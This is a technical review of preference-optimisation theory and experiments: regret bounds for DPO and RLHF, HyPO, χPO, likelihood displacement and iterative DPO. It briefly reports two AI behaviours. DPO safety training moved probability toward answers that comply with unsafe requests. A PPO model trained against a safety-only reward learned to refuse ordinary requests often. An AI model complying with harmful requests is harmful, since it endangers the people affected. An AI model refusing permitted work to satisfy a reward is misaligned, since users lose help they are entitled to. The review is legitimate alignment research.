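The positive results bound the regret, which is the shortfall $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$ of a trained policy $\hat\pi$ against the best one. With global coverage, Theorem 4.1 of Song and colleagues gives

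$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{dpo}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}}\big).$$

The proof starts from the fact that a DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. The policy can therefore do worse than $\pi^*$ only because of reward errors on responses that one of the two policies produces. The accuracy assumption limits those errors on responses drawn from the reference policy. When the responses come from the two policies instead, the mean squared error of a reward difference can grow by a factor of at most $C_{\text{glo}}^2$, so its square root can grow by at most $C_{\text{glo}}$.

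If $C_{\text{glo}} = 10$ and the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the bound is of order 1. For long responses, where the constant is $10^{30}$ or more, the bound is too large to guarantee anything.

For RLHF, Theorem 4.2 replaces the global constant with the local one:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{rlhf}}) \le O\big(C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}}\big), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{kl}} = \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

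Here $\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on reference samples, and $R'$ is the largest absolute score the model can give. The local constant never exceeds the global one, so the RLHF bound is never worse for the same reward error. But a smaller upper bound does not establish that RLHF performs better on a given dataset. Separating the two methods also requires Proposition 4.1, which gives a case where DPO fails and RLHF with bounded rewards does not.

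### Why bounded rewards matter

The theorem uses $R'$ to keep the RLHF policy inside a KL ball. At the optimum, the log-ratio $\log(\pi_{\text{rlhf}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $\hat r/\beta - \log Z$, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward. By Jensen's inequality, $\log Z$ is at least the average of $\hat r/\beta$ under the reference policy. The reverse KL is therefore at most the difference between two averages of $\hat r/\beta$, and both averages lie between $-R'/\beta$ and $R'/\beta$. This gives

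$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{rlhf}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

DPO has no such limit, because nothing caps its implicit reward. In the example with a reference probability of $10^{-30}$, the uncovered response has an implicit reward of about 6.9. A separate reward model with the same scores would lead RLHF to the same policy, which gives that response a probability of 63%. Clipping those scores to between −1 and 1 would lower the response's optimal probability to about $6\times10^{-26}$. Clipping at 20 would leave the score and the bad policy unchanged.

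Clipping doesn't remove moderate reward errors, and these errors are hard to detect on uncommon responses. Suppose a response has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and all other responses score 0. If the reward model wrongly gives this response a clipped score of 1, then at $\beta = 0.1$ its odds are $10^{-4}\times e^{10}$, and the RLHF policy produces it about 69% of the time. Even if the correct score is −1, the squared error of 4 adds only 0.0004 to the average over reference samples, so the reward model can still look accurate.

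With rewards clipped at 20 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL bound is 400 nats. A policy that always gives the same response has a reverse KL equal to minus the logarithm of that response's reference probability. A ball of 400 nats therefore includes every such policy whose response has a reference probability above about $10^{-174}$. For example, the response could be 577 tokens long, with a reference probability of one half for each token. Local coverage of this ball is therefore almost as demanding as global coverage.

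Song and colleagues' experiments suggest that the bound is loose at ordinary settings too. On a summarization task with $\beta = 0.05$, one trained policy's outputs had an average reward-model score of 2.51. $R'$ must be at least that large, so the bound for RLHF is at least 100 nats. DPO, which has no such bound, ended at 69 nats with a model of the same size, so the bound would not rule out even the DPO policy at these settings.

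### HyPO: DPO with a KL penalty on fresh samples

If the difference lies in control of the reverse KL, a developer could add that control to DPO. Song and colleagues first consider minimising the DPO loss subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le 2R'/\beta$, and prove that this version has the same form of regret bound as RLHF. Since $R'$ is unknown in practice, they turn the constraint into a penalty:

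$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

They call the method Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). One training step works as follows.

1. The training program takes a batch of labelled pairs from the fixed dataset and computes the DPO loss.
2. The current policy writes two new responses to each prompt in a second batch. Nobody labels these responses, and no reward model scores them.
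3. For each new response, the program computes $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
4. The program treats this value as a penalty and estimates the gradient of the reverse KL. It compares the penalties of the two responses to each prompt, which reduces the noise in the estimate.
5. It updates the policy on both terms, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the KL term.

Like PPO, HyPO therefore penalizes a response outside the preference data if the model starts producing it often, but HyPO doesn't measure whether that response is good.

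Song and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a dataset for summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged 600 of the summaries. For chat, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. They evaluated the resulting model on AlpacaEval 2, whose length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, and on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

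| Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR win rate, 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| TL;DR reverse KL, 1.4B | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| TL;DR win rate, 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| TL;DR reverse KL, 2.8B | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| MT-Bench average | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The TL;DR results are averages over three random seeds. At 1.4B, the standard deviation was about 2.5 points for each method, so HyPO's 4.3-point lead is only about two standard errors. The evidence at 2.8B is stronger. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model when Song and colleagues extended training to five epochs.

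The chat comparison isolates the effect of the KL term less clearly, because HyPO's penalty there also included a term for response length. The length term may account for some of HyPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2. On MT-Bench, HyPO only matched the original model's score of 8.10, while DPO fell below it.

Sampling also makes HyPO slower. A TL;DR run took four to five hours, compared with one to two for DPO, and one epoch of chat training took 18 hours, compared with three for DPO. HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a value model, but its TL;DR win rate was still below published PPO results. Song and colleagues suggest that a separately learned reward may generalise better. If so, coverage would be only part of the explanation.

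### When an unseen response is the right answer

Penalizing movement towards uncovered responses also has a drawback, because some of them may be better than any response in the data. Song and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which rewards are linear in two features. Three responses have feature vectors $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and the preference pairs compare only the first two.

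The true reward in this example is the first feature plus ten times the second. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make the first response the best and contradict its conclusion.) The three responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. Annotators' comparisons of the first two reveal a gap of 4.5, so replacing half a unit of the first feature with half a unit of the second raises the reward by that amount. The same replacement turns the second response into the third, so the learner can infer that the unseen third response is better by another 4.5.

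With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the unseen response a probability of about 98.9%. The probability of the second response, usually the chosen one in the pairs, falls from 33% to 1.1%. Someone who tracked only the chosen and rejected responses would see both probabilities fall, even though the policy is improving.

The data do cover the third response by a different measure, the feature-based coefficient that Song and colleagues use. It is $\phi(y)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ is the feature vector of a response and $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data. If the data contain the first two responses equally often, the coefficient is 2 for each of them and 10 for the third. The ratio of probabilities for the third response would be infinite, because the data never include it. How much coverage a model needs therefore depends on how well it generalises,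 as well as on which responses its dataset contains.

A simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 preference pairs drawn from the first 50 responses confirmed the effect. Both DPO and an online reinforcement learning method raised the probability of the best response, even though it was absent from the data, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell. In a 500-response simulation where responses shared no features, DPO could instead raise the probability of unseen responses that were worse.

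### Stronger caution with χ² regularisation

Generalisation from a few examples can also go wrong, and the reverse KL penalty may be too weak to contain the damage. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a change to the DPO loss that penalises large departures more heavily. Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with

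$$\phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

When the ratio is large, the linear term dominates, so the implicit reward grows in proportion to the ratio instead of its logarithm. Including this term corresponds to adding a χ² divergence to the KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the optimal χPO policy can multiply a reference probability by at most about $1 + R/\beta$, while the limit under KL alone is about $\exp(R/\beta)$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, those limits are roughly 11 and 22,000.

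Huang and colleagues give an example with a safe response, a good one, a bad one and a group of worthless ones, whose true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4. If ten pairs are sampled from this policy, there is about a 12% chance that they include neither the good response nor the bad one. Suppose the learner must choose between the true reward function and one that swaps the rewards of the good and bad responses. Both fit such a dataset equally well, so the learner may choose the swapped one, which gives the bad response a reward of 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policies are as follows.

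| Policy | Safe | Good | Bad | Worthless | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| χPO | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

χPO has the same wrong reward as DPO but shifts less probability towards it. Increasing $\beta$ would also restrain DPO, at the cost of ignoring more of the correct signal. Huang and colleagues prove with a more elaborate construction that no value of $\beta$ gives DPO the same guarantee.

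The example also weakens the case for RLHF. RLHF with a KL penalty would produce exactly the DPO policy in the table from the same learned reward. That reward already lies between 0 and 1, so bounding it gives no protection. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhu and colleagues (2023) on linear policies, in which the guarantees for both PPO and DPO depend on coverage of every candidate policy.

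χPO has a guarantee that requires much less, called single-policy coverage. For any comparison policy $\pi$, define $C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. With $n$ preference pairs and a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall in expected reward against $\pi$ is at most of order $\sqrt{C^{\pi}/n}$, leaving out factors for the reward range and the size of the policy class. The data need to cover only the policy that χPO hopes to match. In the example, $C^{\pi}$ is 2 for always giving the safe response and 20 for always giving the good one.

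The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, which may be circular, Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for any offline method.

The χPO experiments, also on TL;DR, used a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. After one epoch at the common setting $\beta = 0.05$, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO 55.8%, a difference within the error. After four epochs, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With $\beta = 0.005$ and one epoch, χPO won 50.6% and DPO only 14.7%. χPO's win rate thus fell much less with longer training or weaker regularisation, but its best result was hardly higher than DPO's.

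### Old labels and new labels

Song and colleagues conjectured that single-policy coverage is too weak for ordinary RLHF, because the ratio can be very large even when the KL is small. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) reports that earlier analyses of offline KL-regularised RLHF did obtain guarantees under this condition, bounding the error first at order $1/\sqrt n$ and later at order $1/n$. These results do not settle the conjecture about ordinary RLHF. Huang and colleagues class the method behind the $1/\sqrt n$ result as a pessimistic algorithm. Such algorithms deliberately mark down uncertain responses and are hard to apply faithfully to language models.

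The assumption that the reference policy generated the data is also restrictive, since developers often reuse preference pairs from other models. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) drops this assumption in a more general reinforcement learning setting, but still requires the policy that generated the data to cover every action the reference policy could take in the states that the optimal policy visits.

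A survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), restates the separation between DPO and RLHF as a theorem and attributes it to exploration, since online methods generate their own data and so can find high-reward responses that the dataset lacks. In Song and colleagues' proof, however, RLHF's advantage comes from bounded scores and a KL penalty on the policy's own samples. The policy produces new responses, but the reward model that scores them was trained only on the original pairs.

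Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, instead distinguish methods that use only existing labels from methods that collect new ones. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from preference pairs sampled from the initial policy needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is a feature-based coverage coefficient. This bound applies to DPO and also to RLHF with a reward model trained once, because humans don't label the new samples PPO generates.

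If an annotator labels fresh samples after each round, DPO itself needs only about $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ pairs in total. For an error of 0.01, the factor multiplying $C$ drops from 10,000 to about 5, ignoring constants. Each sufficiently large batch moves the policy closer to the target, so the policy's next samples cover the target better. The proof assumes linear softmax policies and labels that follow the true Bradley–Terry preferences. Most practical systems instead get new labels from an imperfect reward model or another language model.

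## Evidence from trained models that probability moves outside the data

During DPO training, the chosen response often becomes less likely along with the rejected one. The loss still falls as long as the rejected response loses probability faster. Since probabilities sum to one, other responses must become more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and describes it as benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

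### Why the chosen response can lose probability

A DPO step can make the chosen response less likely because all responses share the model's parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ with respect to those parameters. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so for a small step the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

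$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

The gap between the two log-probabilities grows by $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But both log-probabilities fall whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ lies between $\|g_w\|^2$ and a larger $\|g_l\|^2$. For example, with $g_w = (1,0)$ and $g_l = (2,1)$, the chosen response's log-probability falls by one unit and the rejected response's falls by three.

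This requires that the two gradients point in similar directions and that the rejected response have the larger gradient. The directions are likely to be similar when the responses resemble each other, and a response tends to have a larger gradient if it is longer or less probable.

Razin and colleagues developed a related measure that a developer can compute before training, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. At each position in a response, a language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and uses it to calculate the next-token probabilities. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

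$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition for the chosen response's probability to fall. To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained models on separate subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. The chosen responses gained probability in the low-scoring subsets and lost more probability as the score rose. Edit distance, a simpler measure of how much two texts differ, did not predict the losses. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one.

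### Experiments with one-word answers

Earlier researchers had blamed likelihood displacement on limited model capacity, many training examples or tokens, or the SFT phase. Razin and colleagues showed that it can occur with one prompt and one-token responses. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. They first fine-tuned the models on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

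| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "no"; "Yes" and variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
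| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest drop in probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the notable gains went to the same word in lower case or with a leading space. The catastrophic cases occurred when the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings. Displacement also occurred in models that had not gone through SFT before DPO.

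This happens because a token's score is the dot product of its output vector with the model's hidden embedding. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, which raises the score of every token whose vector points that way. Suppose "No" has the vector (1, 1), "Never" (2, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 1), where the first number stands for negation. If "No" is chosen and "Never" rejected, the difference is (−1, 1), which is the vector for "Yes", so the score of "Yes" rises.

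If the probabilities start at 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", moving the hidden embedding by this difference raises "Yes" to about 0.46 and lowers "No" to 0.53. The step also changes the output vectors, which favours "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

### Gains by responses that were already likely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, looked for the missing probability in longer responses. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Every kind lost probability during DPO, including the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, and unrelated text.

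Ren and Sutherland found the gains in the most likely next token at each position of the chosen response. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, faster than SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses it was training on (from −130 to −90).

Ren and Sutherland call the cause the squeezing effect. When a gradient step on the softmax scores pushes one token down, it raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most.

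Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step of size 1 pushes down the last one. The probabilities become about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002. The top token gains about eight percentage points, mostly from the two middle tokens, because the rejected token started with only one. If the step instead pushes down the token with a probability of 0.60, that token falls to 0.44 and the other three gain.

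Squeezing is therefore worst when the rejected response was already unlikely, as it often is in pairs written by people or other models. The upward push on the chosen response would cancel the effect on other tokens if it acted on the same next-token distribution as the downward push on the rejected response. But once the two responses diverge, their next tokens are conditioned on different text, so the cancellation is incomplete.

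The tokens that gain probability may be absent from the preference pairs, but they are common under the reference policy. In Xu and colleagues' three-response example, by contrast, the uncovered response had a reference probability of zero. A reverse KL penalty does little to prevent this kind of squeezing, because raising a response from a reference probability of 0.5 to certainty adds only 0.69 nats of KL divergence, or a penalty of 0.07 at $\beta = 0.1$.

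To reduce squeezing, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, which made the rejected responses more likely. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with an ordinary SFT model, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four epochs of DPO on each model, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. This suggests that squeezing harms quality, although the extra SFT data may have helped in other ways.

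Later work found similar patterns. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a run in which the chosen response became more likely, but so did a response outside the preference data that had been likely after SFT. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the downward push on the rejected response can remain large.

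*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reported that in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, chosen and rejected responses both lost probability while high-confidence outputs gained it. Responses that were already improbable lost the most. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces this squeezing to the updates against rejected responses, which make errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. It proposes an optimiser that penalises this curvature. The problem may also affect methods other than DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to Group Relative Policy Optimization, an online reinforcement learning method, and uses it to identify harmful tokens before an update.

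### Safety training that reduced refusals

The clearest evidence of harm comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. The preference labels favored refusals over non-refusals, and a reward model picked the preferred response when both or neither were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts instead fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

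For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO was therefore training the model to prefer one of two similar texts, as with "No" and "Never", and probability moved to answers that complied with the request. The preference labels for these prompts had never compared such answers with a refusal. Razin and colleagues found a similar drop in refusals when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals.

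Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and increased refusals. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop but increased refusals less. Training on a separate dataset with more varied responses and human labels caused no displacement.

These results cast some doubt on the idea that DPO's problem is mainly a mismatch between the model and its data, because each model wrote its own training pairs and still became less safe. Harmful answers were also normal outputs for the models, since about a quarter of Llama's responses before training were not refusals. The experiment did not include PPO, so it does not show whether a reward model trained on the same pairs would have done better.

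Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign there. They do not establish where the probability goes for long responses in general.

### When a joint fall is expected

A fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always a sign of failure. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises an argument from a 2024 paper by Rafailov, Hejna and co-authors, which starts from the average change in log-probability over responses drawn from the reference policy:

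$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le 0.$$

Any change to the policy therefore lowers the average log-probability of the reference policy's own samples, even if it only moves probability from bad answers to good ones. The log-probability of chosen responses will also fall on average if they are typical of those samples, which is more likely after SFT on the chosen responses.

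*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* gives another benign reason why a preferred response can lose probability. In its analysis, DPO raises a response's probability when the response's true chance of winning is higher than the current policy implies, so DPO can correctly lower the probability of a response that won one comparison by luck.

It is also hard to infer much from the probabilities of two long responses. A log-probability of −140, typical of Ren and Sutherland's plots, corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-61}$, so losing all of it would free almost no probability for other responses. The loss matters only if similar responses also become less likely. *Rethinking DPO* found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses gradually declined under DPO. It infers that similar responses also became less likely and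 that out-of-distribution ones became more likely, but it did not measure either group.

### Pairs from the model and pairs from elsewhere

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, argue that the joint fall results from an imbalance in the loss. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that the gradients have the ratio

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)} = -\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}.$$

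If the chosen response has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.01, the rejected response's gradient is 20 times as large. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit and the chosen response's gradient vanishes. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO first sharply lowers the rejected response's probability, then can no longer raise the chosen one's, and finally disperses probability over unseen responses. These are the three "D" properties in their paper's title.

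The ratio overstates the imbalance, because training adjusts a network's parameters rather than adjusting the probabilities directly. The two gradients are equal and opposite with respect to log-probabilities. *3D-Properties* also finds in its appendix that the token-level gradients are on the same scale, but argues that the imbalance still matters for whole responses.

Yan and colleagues measured the probability of unseen responses directly in a toy experiment. A small network chose among ten responses to each of four prompts, and two of the ten never appeared in the preference pairs. Over 500 epochs, the chosen responses first gained probability and then lost it, while the two unseen responses gained. The effect was mild when the chosen and rejected responses both started out likely, as they would if the model had written them. Developers usually train DPO for only a few epochs, and Yan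 and colleagues say the toy setting amplifies the effect.

They also trained Baichuan2 language models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using four combinations of response sources. For the 13B model, the table shows the changes in average log-probability per token and the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks. Before this training, the model scored 6.0%.

| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Full marks |
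|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 7.9% |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2 | +0.05 | −0.31 | 4.8% |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.07 | −0.17 | 4.3% |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen | +0.09 | −0.12 | 3.2% |

The chosen responses lost probability only in the most successful run. In the other three, they gained probability while the model got worse at mathematics. The 33B model had the same pattern of rises and falls, but all four versions scored between 28.2% and 29.9%, above its starting score of 25.7%. A fall in the probability of both chosen and rejected responses is therefore a poor guide to whether DPO has worked.

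Yan and colleagues attribute the success of the first run to how slowly the probability of its rejected responses fell. The other 13B runs do not fit this explanation well, since the one with the fastest decline came second. The results support the simpler claim that DPO does better on response pairs generated by the model itself, although the responses treated as the 13B model's own came from the 33B version.

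### Changing the reference model

Xu and colleagues tested how DPO responds to a mismatch between the model and the preference data. They scored the trained models' outputs but did not measure the probability of responses outside that data, so their results are only indirect evidence of displacement. The reverse KL that Song and colleagues measured on summaries is more direct evidence, because it averages over the trained model's own samples.

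The first test used Llama 2 7B and SafeRLHF. Xu and colleagues first ran DPO on a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so its responses differed from those in the preference pairs. They then fine-tuned that model on safe responses from SafeRLHF and ran DPO again with the new model as the reference. Finally, they removed pairs in which both responses had the same safety label. The dataset's evaluation model scored helpfulness relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset.

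| Training | Helpfulness | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca model before DPO | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after SFT on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Also removing pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Also removing pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |

PPO depended much less on the starting model. Its safety rate was 99.5% when it started from the Alpaca model and 99.6% after the extra SFT, while its helpfulness rose from 1.69 to 4.47. Iterative DPO reached 99.9% safety, but its helpfulness was low.

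The extra SFT improved DPO's safety rate by 16.4 percentage points, but it changed the starting model as well as the reference, and training on safe responses can make a model safer even without DPO. A later table in the paper lists a Llama 2 SFT model, probably this one, with a safety rate of 52.1%. If it is the same model, SFT alone supplied about 10 of the 16 points. DPO would still have added more from the closer starting point, about 20 points compared with 14 from the Alpaca model.

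The second test used programming problems from APPS and CodeLlama-13B. Starting from the pretrained model, DPO solved 0.24% of problems within five attempts, while PPO solved 13.8%. Starting from an SFT model closer to the preference data, the figures were 12.8% and 15.1%. (Another table gives 12.0% for DPO.)

DPO's large improvement came almost entirely from the better starting model, since the SFT model alone already scored about 12.7% (the average of the paper's separate results, weighted by the number of problems at each difficulty level). PPO also had an advantage unrelated to its KL penalty, because test cases gave an accurate reward for every new program it wrote. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can fail badly from a distant starting point, but not that responses outside the preference data caused the failure.

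### Removing pairs and narrowing the data

Xu and colleagues attribute the gains from filtering in SafeRLHF to the removal of noisy or controversial labels. Displacement could also have contributed, because two responses with the same safety label may be similar, like the pairs of refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

But filtering also changes what DPO learns from the labels. A pair of unsafe responses trains DPO to favour one of them, so removing such pairs should improve safety regardless of how probability moves outside the data. Once pairs of safe responses are also removed, every remaining pair has a safe response labelled as better than an unsafe one. This would explain why safety rose to 95.8% while helpfulness fell from 2.46 to −2.86.

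PPO was sensitive to the same filtering. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised its helpfulness to 5.88 but lowered its safety rate to 92.6%. Also removing pairs in which both responses were safe cut helpfulness to −8.04, with a safety rate of 94.9%, and the model often refused to answer. Xu and colleagues explain that refusing is always a safe option when the reward model measures only safety.

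The size of PPO's change is uncertain because the comparison uses different baselines for PPO and DPO. The unfiltered PPO result matches the run that started from the Alpaca model, while the unfiltered DPO result matches the run after SFT on safe responses. If the filtered PPO runs also followed that extra SFT, the first filter raised helpfulness by 1.4 points rather than 4.2.

In the last test, Xu and colleagues trained only on the "helpful-base" part of HH-RLHF and scored the results with a separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The SFT model scored 0.532.

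| Training data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 0.615 | 0.718 |
| Helpful-base subset | 0.544 | 0.602 |

PPO lost more points than DPO (0.116 compared with 0.071), but DPO lost a larger share of its improvement over SFT (about 86%, compared with about 62% for PPO). The subset is smaller than the full dataset and leaves out the comparisons about harmlessness, so the drops could reflect less data or a different training goal as well as poorer coverage.

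## Iterative and online DPO

Iterative DPO trains on the model's own recent responses instead of a fixed dataset. Developers sample from the current model, label the samples, train on them with the DPO loss and repeat. If training has made responses outside the original pairs more likely, those responses can appear among the new samples and be labeled. Xu and colleagues recommend the method for this reason, provided developers label each round of samples carefully.

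### How the methods differ

Methods in this family differ in how often they draw new samples. Statistical rejection sampling (RSO), a 2023 method by Liu and colleagues, draws them once. It trains a reward model, uses it to filter responses until they resemble samples from the optimal policy, and then runs ordinary DPO. Iterative DPO draws new samples in each of a few rounds, and online DPO draws them for every training batch, as PPO does.

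The labels can come from people, but this is expensive. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) notes that Meta's Llama 2 project collected about 1.4 million comparisons during training, on top of 1.5 million existing ones. Most open projects use a reward model or another language model instead. For programming problems, Xu and colleagues ran the generated code against test cases. Yuan and colleagues (2024) introduced "self-rewarding" training, in which the model judges its own responses.

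Developers must also decide whether to update the reference policy between rounds. Xu and colleagues replaced it after every round with the model they had just trained, while Xiong and colleagues kept the original SFT model throughout.

### The training loop

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published a full recipe for a model with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B. It works as follows.

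1. The researchers train a reward model on existing preference pairs. The SFT model serves as both the first policy and the reference policy.
2. The current policy writes several responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. It writes half of them at a higher sampling temperature, which makes them more varied.
3. The reward model scores the responses. The highest-scoring response to each prompt becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. If the two are identical, the researchers drop the pair.
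4. DPO trains the policy on the collected pairs for two epochs, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the SFT model still as the reference.
5. The new policy returns to step 2. After three rounds, the researchers keep the policy that does best on a validation set.

Each round continues training the policy from the previous round. Restarting from the SFT model each time would have doubled the training time, and Dong and colleagues saw no drop in performance from continuing instead.

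Taking the best and worst of several responses gives a clearer contrast than taking two at random, and it keeps the pairs close to what the policy typically generates. The distribution of the best of $n$ samples has a KL divergence from the policy of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.2 nats for eight samples.

### How fresh samples correct the policy

The far policy from the earlier example gave the uncovered response a probability of 0.92. If two new responses are sampled from this policy, there is about a 15% chance that exactly one of them is the uncovered response. With eight samples, the chance of getting both the uncovered response and at least one other rises to 49%. If the uncovered response is in fact the worst of the three, a correct labeller who compares it with another response marks it as the loser, and DPO lowers its probability.

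A dataset collected before training would rarely contain such comparisons if the policy moved far from where it started. Xiong and colleagues cite a PPO run by Anthropic in which the KL divergence from the starting model exceeded 25 nats. A typical response from such a policy can be about 70 billion ($e^{25}$) times as likely as it was under the starting model.

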